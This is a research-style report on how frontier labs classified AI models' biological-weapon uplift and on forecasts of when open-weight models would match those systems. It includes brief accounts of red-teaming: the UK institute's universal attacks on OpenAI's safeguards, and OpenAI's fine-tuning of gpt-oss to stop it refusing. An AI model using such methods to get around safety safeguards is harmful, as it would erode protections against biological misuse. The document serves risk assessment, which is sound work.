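OpenAI's preparation probably influenced the timing as well. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. By then OpenAI was building the safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute had tested an early version of them on o3. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of Agent, and OpenAI patched them all. In July, OpenAI did not say that it had waited until its safeguards were ready, but a planned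 switch at the next major release fits the evidence better than a sudden increase in biological ability. Anthropic had planned the same kind of switch for Opus 4.

### GPT-5 and its successors

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for more capable updates, while describing it as still on the cusp of that level. GPT-5 and o3 performed similarly in SecureBio's tests for that release, which also included Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI.

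| SecureBio test | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 42.0% | 41.4% | not given | 22.6% |
| VCT, text questions only | 44.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% | not given |
| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | 37.4% | not given |

OpenAI treated only one of o3 and GPT-5 as High, although their VCT scores differ by less than scores vary between runs of the same model. According to Transformer, xAI had released Grok 4 about a week before ChatGPT Agent without publishing any safety information.

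OpenAI has since extended the High classification to faster and cheaper models. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the company's quick-response "Instant" models that it treated as High in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) applies the classification to all three models in that family, including Luna, the cheapest.

By then OpenAI was publishing the score on each test that it considered indicative of High capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, lists these scores as 31% on virology troubleshooting, 54% on protocol troubleshooting, 80% on tacit knowledge and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, a newer test based on unpublished procedures from scientists' own laboratories. The updated models exceeded three of the four. GPT-5 would have exceeded two at most, because it had scored below 54% on protocol troubleshooting and below 80% on tacit knowledge. By these later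 standards, the first systems that OpenAI treated as High look borderline.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, OpenAI again concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat a model as High, and added that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Astra scored 55.8% on virology troubleshooting and exceeded three of the four indicative scores. It reached the 80% mark on tacit knowledge only after an adjustment that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raised its score from 63.3% to 90% and gives an upper bound on what the model knows. Two of the three tests that Astra passed may now be too easy to be useful, and OpenAI is considering retiring them.

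### A range for open-weight models to match

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are even closer in practice than their wording suggests, because the threat model in ChatGPT Agent's system card covers novices who "acquire or create and deploy" a known threat. But OpenAI's baseline is two years older than Anthropic's, so the same model should look at least as helpful under OpenAI's definition, and probably more helpful.

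The two companies relied on quite different evidence. Anthropic used its planning trial, which had numerical limits for the result. OpenAI used troubleshooting tests, expert opinion and comparisons with earlier models, and in July 2025 it did not say what score would count as High. Both companies acted as a precaution, so their similar decisions within eight weeks are weaker evidence that either system had reached its threshold than they might appear.

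A forecaster asking when open-weight models will match "the first High system" must choose among several targets. On the VCT, a score of about 42% would match o3 and GPT-5, and Agent's results on the hard and easy questions that SecureBio tried suggest it was near the same level. But that score would not show that a model could match Agent at gathering and combining sources. To test that, evaluators would have to give the open-weight model a browser and search tools, and the result would depend partly on how good those tools were.

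Even for o3, the score to match depends on the version. On SecureBio's human pathogen test, the ordinary version scored 58.3% and the helpful-only version 46.0%, so an open-weight model scoring 50% would outscore only the helpful-only version.

The forecast also depends on which model is the target. A seven-month lag ends in November 2025 if counted from o3's release in April, or in February 2026 if counted from Agent's launch in July. This three-month shift is as large as the effect of changing the lag from four months to seven.

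## May to autumn 2025: the first projections of when open models would catch up

On 29 May 2025, a week after Anthropic released Opus 4, Lawfare published Steven Adler's *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, which asked what would happen once anyone could download a model like it. Adler had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities and designed some of the industry's first biological weapons evaluations. He treated the release as a "leading indicator", arguing that when one company demonstrates an ability, similar models from other companies usually soon follow.

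Adler thought Anthropic had needed no secret technique to build Opus 4. Developers broadly understood how to train such a model and could still get more of the data and chips that improve models. He expected a few companies to match Opus 4 first and considerably more to follow. Some would take fewer precautions than Anthropic, because no American law required any.

Adler's main precedent was DeepSeek's R1, a model anyone could download. In September 2024 OpenAI had previewed o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 roughly matched it four months later, in January 2025. Adler thought this match had posed little specific risk because DeepSeek had reproduced general reasoning. Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's model and found that it had few guardrails against sensitive biological questions but was not yet highly capable in biology. Adler worried about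 a later release with equally few guardrails and the ability of Opus 4.

Adler gave no date. "We don't know exactly when such a model will come about," he wrote, because companies hold finished models back for different lengths of time before announcing them. OpenAI was rumoured to have had something like o1 for months before the preview, which would mean DeepSeek took longer to catch up than it appeared. But some company might already have a model as good as Opus 4 that it uses only internally. He also acknowledged that Anthropic might have overestimated the danger, or that laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than knowledge, though he did not find this especially likely.

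His forecast is hard to score because he predicted that widely accessible systems able to help ordinary people develop biological weapons would arrive "soon", and offered four months as an imperfect comparison. Anyone who wanted a date had to assume how long open models would take to catch up.

### The lags available in mid-2025

The best-known estimate came from a November 2024 study by Epoch AI, which compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Ben Cottier, who led the study, told TIME that the best open model performed as well as closed ones "but with a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found that matching it took more than a year on WeirdML, a test of difficult coding tasks.

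The one-year figure summarised Epoch AI's lags, which ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations.

The lag measured for a single open-weight model depends on which closed model it is compared with. A commenter on the Manifold prediction market question *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* argued that Llama 3.1 405B was at least as good as the early GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, which would make the lag eight months instead of 16. Both figures can be right, because open-weight models improve in steps and one release can pass both an old closed model and a newer one. The lag is then longer for the older model, partly because nobody had released an open-weight model of intermediate ability.

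A third figure for Llama came from Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. Manifold's *Delay from the best “closed-source” model release*, a copy of one of his forecasting questions, describes a "two year delay" between GPT-4 and Llama's 405B model. But the question's rules count the delay from when a closed model first becomes available to a broad audience. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so under those rules the delay was again 16 months.

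The interval between o1 and R1 depends just as much on the starting point. A commenter on the same Manifold question pointed out that OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 but released the full version in December. If R1 matched the full version, DeepSeek needed only about six weeks. Adler's four months is the more cautious reading, because it starts when OpenAI first showed the public what the new method could do.

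R1's release also showed that the gap in benchmark scores is a poor guide to how long open models will take to catch up. Epoch AI found that o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model in December 2024, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. R1 came out the next month.

### Adding a lag to a date

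The projection itself is one addition:

expected date of an open-weight match = reference date + lag

The reference date is the release date of the reference system. The table applies the three main lags to the releases of Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent.

| Lag | Precedent | From Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | From ChatGPT Agent (17 July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | o1 preview to R1 | September 2025 | November 2025 |
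| 12 months | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| 16 months | GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B | September 2026 | November 2026 |

The projected date depends far more on the choice of lag than on the choice of system. Moving from the shortest lag to the longest shifts the date by a year, while switching from Opus 4 to Agent shifts it by eight weeks. Epoch AI's full range of 5 to 22 months would widen the spread further, giving dates from October 2025 to March 2027 for Opus 4. Reading R1 as evidence of a six-week lag gives early July 2025, before OpenAI launched Agent.

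A single date also hides how unsure a forecaster is about the lag. A fuller version of the projection gives a probability for each date T:

P(match by T) = P(lag ≤ T − reference date)

If a forecaster considers the three lags in the table equally likely, the chance that an open-weight model will have matched Opus 4 is one in three by the end of September 2025, two in three by the end of May 2026, and 100% by the end of September 2026. The last figure is too high because this simple method ignores the possibility that the lag will be longer than any in the table, or that nobody will ever release such a model.

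Both formulas give the date when people can download a matching model, but some of them will not be able to run it. Adler's worst case was a model "loadable to the computer of any amateur scientist", whereas the largest open-weight models need servers that most people would have to rent. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. At that rate, models of this size would match Opus 4 by May 2026 and Agent by July 2026.

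### Forecasts that came with dates or odds

Several forecasters published dates or probabilities in 2025, though mostly for related events. The most detailed were in *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post written after the release of GPT-5 in August. It gave late 2025 as the median date by which AI would be able to help novices acquire and deploy known biological weapons, meaning that an earlier and a later date were considered equally likely. It forecast that AI would be able to help experts develop novel weapons in late 2026, and help novices do so in early 2028.

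The first date was based largely on the companies' statements. OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" and Anthropic could not rule out the ability, so the author judged that AI did not quite have it yet but was at most a few months away.

The second date came from a trend in software engineering. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5 this was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the length had been doubling roughly every four months. About two doublings would bring it to eight hours in April 2026. Models had succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long, so reliable work on eight-hour tasks would take two more doublings, until December 2026. The author assumed that a model at that level could do much of an expert's work, but called such measures "at best very weak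 proxies" for biological ability. The 2028 date was even less precise, as it came from the author's guess at when AI would match humans in general.

These dates apply to any AI system, including closed ones, so estimating dates for open-weight models requires adding a lag. Adding 4 months to late 2025 gives spring 2026, and adding 12 months gives late 2026. Both are later than the dates in the table above because the table starts from the day a company could no longer rule out the ability, while the blog post starts from the day its author expected models to have it. The author thought open models had already "likely passed" the threshold for the easier task of helping experts with known weapons.

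The questions on forecasting websites were narrower. Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, had a question on whether OpenAI would report a High score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks by the end of 2025 (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, 2024). On Manifold, users could bet on another question from Carlini, *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk*. The table lists these forecasts with the wording used to score them.

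| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *AI and Biological Risk* | AI can "support human novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons" | median late 2025 |
| *AI and Biological Risk* | AI can "support human experts in developing novel biological weapons" | median late 2026 |
| *AI and Biological Risk* | AI can "support human novices in developing novel biological weapons" | median early 2028 |
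| Metaculus | OpenAI reports a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" by 31 December 2025 | 27% in January 2025, 40% in July |
| Manifold | AI can "meaningfully improve the ability of non-expert humans" to cause severe harm | 57% by January 2026, 75% by January 2027 |
| Manifold | Open-source AI remains at least one year behind closed AI | 74% |

Only nine forecasters produced the July number on Metaculus, and only four traders set the price on Carlini's question. That question also covers sophisticated cyberattacks, so a model that helped only with hacking would count.

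Questions like the one on Metaculus measure what companies announce, which in 2025 was not the same as what their models could do. By the time *AI and Biological Risk* appeared, the Metaculus forecast had risen only to 65%, although OpenAI had already treated Agent as High. On a similar question, forecasters gave a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce by the end of the year that one of its systems "is ASL-3", months after Anthropic had released Opus 4 under that standard. Forecasters may have doubted that treating a model this way as a precaution would count as finding that it had reached the threshold.

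Research on the size of the danger used clearer definitions. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, defined a threshold that a randomised trial could test. An AI system crosses it if it enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to complete a difficult virology procedure and helps write attack plans that an expert panel finds satisfactory. He estimated that crossing the threshold without further protections would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. This estimate covers what would happen after a system crosses the threshold, so it can't be used to project when one will.

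One post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models*, did add a lag directly to the dates in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about how AI might develop. The post objected that the scenario barely mentioned open models. It argued that with a one-year lag, open models would match each of the scenario's closed models a year later. An extremely dangerous biological ability that appears in the scenario in February 2028 would then be available to basically anyone by February 2029.

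Kokotajlo replied that open-weight models would not be good enough in 2025 to 2027 to make a dangerous virus on their own, and that few groups wanted to make one even with some help. He thought "some minor lab" might release a model in 2028 equivalent to the scenario's best model from February 2027, which implies a lag of 11 to 22 months. His main disagreement was that, in his scenario, much stronger closed systems would by then be helping governments find and stop attackers, so a model a year behind the best would matter less than it does today.

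### Would biology keep pace with general ability?

A forecaster who applies these lags to biology has to assume that open-weight models catch up there about as fast as in general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding.

SecureBio attributed the high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to models having trained on the whole field's writing, and developers of open-weight models train on much of the same literature. Their models might therefore get better at virology as their general ability improves, even if no one aims for that.

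But the reference systems had advantages that a general index can fail to measure. Most VCT questions include an image, and R1 reads only text, so it could not have attempted them properly. Agent's strength in searching and combining sources also depended on its tools. Both differences would make open models catch up later in biology than in general ability.

Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek's model was not yet highly capable in biology is only weak evidence of an extra delay. OpenAI had not treated o1 as High either, so R1 could have equalled o1 in biology and still fallen well short of the threshold. Epoch AI's range of 5 to 22 months gives a better sense of how far the lag for a single skill can differ from the average. The 12-month projection would be 7 months too late if the lag in biology were 5 months, and 10 months too early if it were 22.

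### Release dates and finished models

Adler's point about hidden models can be made exact. Suppose OpenAI had finished o1 some months before it showed the model to anyone. DeepSeek then took longer to match o1's ability than the release dates suggest. But Anthropic had also finished Opus 4 before releasing it, so the clock for matching Opus 4 started earlier too. Putting the two together gives:

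corrected date = reference date + measured lag + (time the older closed model was held back − time the reference system was held back)

If OpenAI and Anthropic held their models equally long before release, the simple projection needs no correction. If OpenAI held o1 for three months and Anthropic held Opus 4 for one, the four-month projection moves from September to November 2025. If Anthropic held its model longer than OpenAI did, the date moves earlier. The three-month and one-month figures are hypothetical, since neither company published its actual waiting time.

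Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, acknowledge that comparing released models understates how far ahead closed developers are, because it leaves out unreleased models. This matters for judging who leads in technology, but less for projecting when the public will be able to download a comparable model. A forecaster who measures from release to release can ignore delays before release as long as they stay similar.

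Open-weight developers can also hold models back. If one of them had already trained a model as capable as Opus 4 by May 2025, it could have released that model sooner than any precedent implied.

Another error comes from treating the date a company took a precaution as the date a model first had the relevant ability. The timing of both decisions probably depended on the companies' preparations as well as their test results. If an earlier model, such as o3, already had that ability, every date in the projection table is too late.

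### Whether the lag would hold

The o1 and GPT-4 precedents differ by a factor of four, and which one suits Opus 4 depends partly on why they differ. A commenter on *It Is Untenable* attributed the difference to training costs. Until 2024, each new leading model had cost far more to train than the last, which kept most imitators out, but reasoning could be added cheaply to an existing model. One group had spent about $4,500 on extra training to make a very small model competitive with leading ones at mathematics, though at little else.

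On this account, a new training method spreads within months, while an advance that depends on an enormous training run takes much longer to copy. Opus 4 probably benefited from both kinds of advance. Adler saw "very little 'secret sauce' left", which would suggest the shorter lag, but he also expected the necessary data and computing to require considerable investment.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that open models would fall further behind, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. *It Is Untenable* described this prediction as "not holding up well", citing Epoch AI's estimate of a one-year lag. But a single estimate of the lag cannot show whether it is growing or shrinking.

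Other evidence did suggest that open models were catching up. A Metaculus question by RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, asked whether an open model would be among the most advanced at the start of each year. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said the lag was less than one year and shrinking. The Manifold traders who gave a 74% probability to a lag of at least a year evidently disagreed, as did some who pointed to Llama 4. *Beyond the Binary* described DeepSeek's and Meta's latest releases as mixed signals.

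Projections based on GPT-4 and Llama were too late if the lag was shrinking, while Adler's estimate of four months was too early if R1 was an exception. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the second possibility. It found that the gap had been smallest around the release of R1, which Adler had used for his comparison.

The lag of Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open-weight models, has also varied too much for a forecast to rely on any single interval. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Gaps of that size would have Chinese models matching Opus 4 between September 2025 and July 2026.

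### Who would publish, and what they would leave out

The projections also assume that someone able to match Opus 4 would publish the weights. Kokotajlo thought this was "not at all guaranteed", given the obvious risks. His critic expected releases to continue because Meta was committed to them in principle and OpenAI was preparing an open-weight model.

If developers stopped releasing open models, the match would come later or might never come. A longer lag can't represent a match that never comes, so a forecaster needs a separate probability for that outcome. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that a capable developer will eventually release a matching open model would multiply the probability of a match by 0.9 at every date. In the example with three equally likely lags, the chance of a match by the end of May 2026 falls from 67% to 60%, and the chance never rises above 90% at any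 later date.

The projection required only that one developer keep releasing open-weight models. If Meta stopped but DeepSeek did not, the expected date would depend on DeepSeek's lag, which might be no longer than Meta's. One developer's decision to stop would therefore delay the match only if that developer would otherwise have been first. Adler stressed that safety practices were voluntary and that American law would have limited influence over a Chinese company.

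The same reasoning applies to developers who leave hazardous biology out of their training data. A filtered model could match Opus 4 on a general index on the projected date and still score far lower in virology. A projection based on general ability would then be too early for biological ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited evidence that filtering can prevent misuse more robustly than other methods, though it described the protections for open-weight models as immature overall. Filtering would postpone the match for long only if it worked and every developer close to the level of Opus 4 used it.

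## August 2025: OpenAI tests its own open-weight model against the threshold

On 5 August 2025, 19 days after launching ChatGPT Agent as a High capability system, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The larger model fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI could not apply Agent's filters and account bans to a model running on someone else's computer, so it had to show that gpt-oss did not need them.

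Developers had usually assessed open-weight models by measuring how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published with the gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that a determined attacker would alter the model before using it. They therefore made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, trained it to do as well as possible at biology, and tested it. OpenAI has not released this version. A parallel version for hacking did no better than o3.

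OpenAI assumed the attacker would be a group far more capable than a novice, with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. The result was meant as an upper estimate of how much the model could help novices after someone else had altered it. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, points out that this does not cover a better-funded biology start-up, which might retrain the model extensively and then publish it.

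OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about biology: whether such an attacker could raise the model to High capability, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what people could already do with open-weight models.

To answer them, OpenAI compared the strengthened model with o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, and gave both o3 and the strengthened model a web browser. The Chinese models were not strengthened, and they had no browser in OpenAI's own tests.

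### Level on knowledge, behind on troubleshooting

The table gives the scores from the study's charts, which Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* transcribes.

| OpenAI's test | Strengthened gpt-oss | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | 71.5% | 72.0% | 74.4% | 66.6% | 76.8% | about 20% |
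| Tacit knowledge | 75.7% | 76.9% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 28.2% | 39.2% | 23.8% | 15.4% | 22.1% | median 42%, consensus 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 80th percentile 36.4% |

The strengthened model and o3 scored about the same on the first two tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but the charted scores show it 1.2 points behind, and Zhang (2026) reports the same gap in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight*. The difference hardly matters, since the margins of error on some of these tests are several points wide.

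The gap between the models was clearer on the troubleshooting tests. On the 108 protocol questions, the strengthened model was 11 points behind o3, or about 12 questions. On TroubleshootingBench it was 6.5 points behind, or about three questions out of 52. OpenAI had added TroubleshootingBench after outside reviewers asked for more evidence on this skill. Its procedures are unpublished, so a model cannot look up the answers. Every model scored well below skilled humans on both tests.

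SecureBio tested the models separately, and its results were closer. The last column shows Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1. Wallace and colleagues used it to estimate what R1 could do with a browser.

| SecureBio's test | Strengthened gpt-oss | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | R1 with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 53.6% | 49.0% | 44.1% | 50.6% |
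| Molecular biology | 48.8% | 47.5% | 43.0% | 44.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.9% | 54.8% | 26.7% | 43.1% |

The strengthened model beat o3 on two of these tests and lost on the third, and their average scores are almost identical. SecureBio also ran the 101 text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), because gpt-oss can't read images, but Papernotes gives no o3 score for them. Across all four tests, Wallace and colleagues describe the strengthened model as similar to o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than R1 with browsing. Their abstract says gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, which fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's. However, in longer work, such as biological design tasks and open-ended questioning by its staff, SecureBio found the strengthened model less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep.

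The result also depends on which version of o3 is used for comparison. Against the ordinary o3, the strengthened gpt-oss would be 4.7 points behind on human pathogens instead of 4.6 ahead, but it would lead by 3.8 points on World-Class Biology. Differences this small are weak evidence that either model is better.

Tools had a larger effect. On World-Class Biology, R1 scored 26.7% by itself and 43.1% in Perplexity's product. The 16-point gain probably comes more from searching than from a better underlying model. The Chinese models in the first table were tested without a browser, so their scores understate what someone could do with them.

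### OpenAI's case for releasing the model

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that even the strengthened model did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to advance open-weight models significantly, because another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most tests.

That second answer is about marginal risk, which is how much a new model adds to the harm people could already do with existing ones. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, arguing that a developer can do little about an open-weight model after publishing it. This reason is incomplete, because a model's total risk also matters more when the developer can't withdraw it. A better reason is that nobody could withdraw Kimi K2 or R1 either. If those models already gave an attacker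 nearly everything gpt-oss could, keeping gpt-oss private would have prevented little additional harm.

The argument therefore depends on how small the remainder was. OpenAI first measured it by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the strengthened version of gpt-oss was generally better. Then Alibaba and Moonshot AI released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that they had advanced far enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out.

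The scores support this only in part. Kimi K2 cut the strengthened model's lead on tacit knowledge from 7 points to about 1. But R1-0528 was still the best Chinese model on both troubleshooting tests, so the two newer models did not reduce the lead there. They also came out too late for SecureBio's tests.

gpt-oss made its largest advance over existing open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench. Before its release, the best open-weight model was 13.8 points behind o3. The strengthened gpt-oss closed more than half of that gap. The version that anyone could download, tested without a browser, scored 23.0% and closed a third of it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that both versions were significantly better than the competition on this test, but they judged that the release "may contribute a small amount" of new biological capability overall.

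In OpenAI's favour, the unequal conditions exaggerated the lead. With the same extra training and a browser, the Chinese models would probably have done better, so the true marginal risk was probably smaller than it appears in the table. But test scores do not measure how easy a model is to use, a limitation Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for a model that runs on one processor. If two models score the same but far more people can run one of them, releasing that one adds risk that the scores miss.

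OpenAI compared its model with a version of o3 that never refuses requests, which was meant to represent the most help an attacker could get from a closed model by defeating its safeguards. If those safeguards usually work, few attackers can get that much help, and the only fair baseline is other open-weight models. Zhang notes that estimates of marginal risk can mislead for this kind of reason, because people have to agree on what would otherwise be available.

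### Small steps can still reach the threshold

Judging releases by marginal risk has a more basic weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some test, 80 would be dangerous, and developers consider an improvement of 4 points too small to matter. Five such improvements in a row would reach 80, and each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. OpenAI justified gpt-oss partly by pointing to Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and the next developer could point to gpt-oss.

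Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could otherwise "progressively push the frontier" to High without any single large jump. OpenAI did apply an absolute limit in this case by first asking whether the strengthened model reached High, which makes its argument considerably better than one based on marginal risk alone. But a limit can stop a series of small steps only if people can tell when a model has crossed it.

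METR tried to find out where the High threshold was. It had noticed that o3 exceeded the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on protocol troubleshooting, so that test seemed especially important in keeping a model below High. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but did not share them.

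The outside reviewers also recommended dropping protocol troubleshooting from the thresholds, because it captures real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap in the assessment. Both positions are reasonable, but much of the case for calling gpt-oss safe to release depended on this skill and the closely related one that TroubleshootingBench measures.

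The reviewers improved the study. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations that METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang submitted, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It also corrected the protocol test, which had overstated the models' scores, and reran every model. However, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR's task did not include judging whether the release was a good idea, and no other outside body judged this either.

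### How much rested on o3

OpenAI's case that the strengthened gpt-oss was below High relied largely on a comparison with o3. The strengthened model was no better than o3 overall, and OpenAI had classed o3 as below High. If o3 belonged in the High category, the comparison would not be reassuring, because a model nearly as good as o3 might belong there too.

OpenAI said in July that o3 was already close to the threshold. The open-weight model was only slightly below o3, which is a small margin to rely on when nobody outside the company knows where the threshold is.

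The indicative scores that OpenAI published a year later make the classification of o3 look more defensible. Both o3 and the strengthened gpt-oss would have missed the scores for tacit knowledge, protocol troubleshooting and TroubleshootingBench, and gpt-oss would have missed the two troubleshooting scores by a wide margin. But ChatGPT Agent would also have missed the scores for tacit knowledge and protocol troubleshooting, and OpenAI treated it as High anyway, so missing those scores does not show that gpt-oss was safely below the level at which OpenAI had acted in July.

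OpenAI was unsure whether either model was High. It treated Agent as High as a precaution, but concluded that gpt-oss was not. These decisions are compatible, since Agent had better results, especially at finding rare knowledge. But treating Agent as High meant launching it with more safeguards, while treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing it at all. This gives a company a reason to be less cautious about an open-weight model, even though it should be more cautious because it cannot recall the weights after release. No published evidence shows that this incentive influenced OpenAI, but clear criteria set in advance would have ruled out that possibility.

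The wording of the conclusion later changed slightly. The 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ended by saying that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The version presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026 instead says that the results led its authors to believe that the net new harm was "limited".

### What forecasters could take from the scores

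The study helps in projecting when open-weight models would match the first restricted systems because, unlike general benchmarks, it provided scores for both kinds of model on the same biology tests. OpenAI had released o3 in April, about four months before gpt-oss. If a match means a score that is not clearly lower, the strengthened model had matched o3 on four of the seven tests above: long-form questions, tacit knowledge, human pathogens and molecular biology. That agrees with the four-month lag that Adler had taken from R1. Open-weight models had not caught up on the two troubleshooting tests or World-Class Biology, so the lag on those tests was longer than four months by an unknown amount.

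A forecast about models people could download would have used different scores. The released gpt-oss, with no browser or extra training, scored 68.0% on tacit knowledge and 26.5% on protocol troubleshooting, about 9 and 13 points behind o3. Kimi K2 was only 2.3 points behind o3 on tacit knowledge, and Qwen3 Thinking already scored higher than o3 on the long-form questions. No single open-weight model did best on every test, so the date of a match also depended on whether one model had to pass them all.

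The study included neither Agent nor Opus 4, so none of these scores directly compares an open-weight model with a reference system. Agent had outperformed o3 on protocol troubleshooting and World-Class Biology questions, two of the areas where gpt-oss trailed o3 most. In those areas, gpt-oss probably trailed Agent by even more.

Opus 4 may have been further ahead too. In a later round of testing, SecureBio found that Opus 4 was one of only two models to outscore a pre-release model on human pathogens and molecular biology. This comparison used refusal-corrected scores, which count only the questions a model agreed to answer. The two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, and those they answered may have been easier than the rest. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that matched o3 on these tests also matched Opus 4.

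The biology ability of gpt-oss appears to have kept pace with its general ability, even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction. Stricter filtering might still work, since halving the biology text is a much milder measure than removing everything hazardous. But forecasters could no longer assume that modest efforts of this kind would delay a match.

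Using gpt-oss to measure lag is complicated because OpenAI already knew how to build models like o3, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had to work it out. The gap between o3 and gpt-oss reflects what OpenAI chose to build and publish as well as what was technically possible. Although gpt-oss fell short of OpenAI's threshold for High capability, Wallace and colleagues at the company wrote that even small open-weight models might reach it if progress continued at a similar pace, but gave no date.

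## October 2025 to autumn 2026: new measurements of the lag disagree

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, forecasters were still using lags measured on models from 2024 and early 2025. Over the following year, Epoch AI, two government institutes and several independent analysts measured the lag again. Their averages range from three to ten months. For a system released in May 2025, those averages put the open-weight match anywhere from August 2025 to March 2026.

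### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is informative only for a while. Early models all score near zero on it, and later ones all score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by placing many benchmarks and many models on one scale. It uses a technique from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. In its simplest form:

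expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 148 should score about 69%, and one with an ability of 160 about 88%. Epoch AI fits all these numbers at once to match the scores it has collected as closely as possible.

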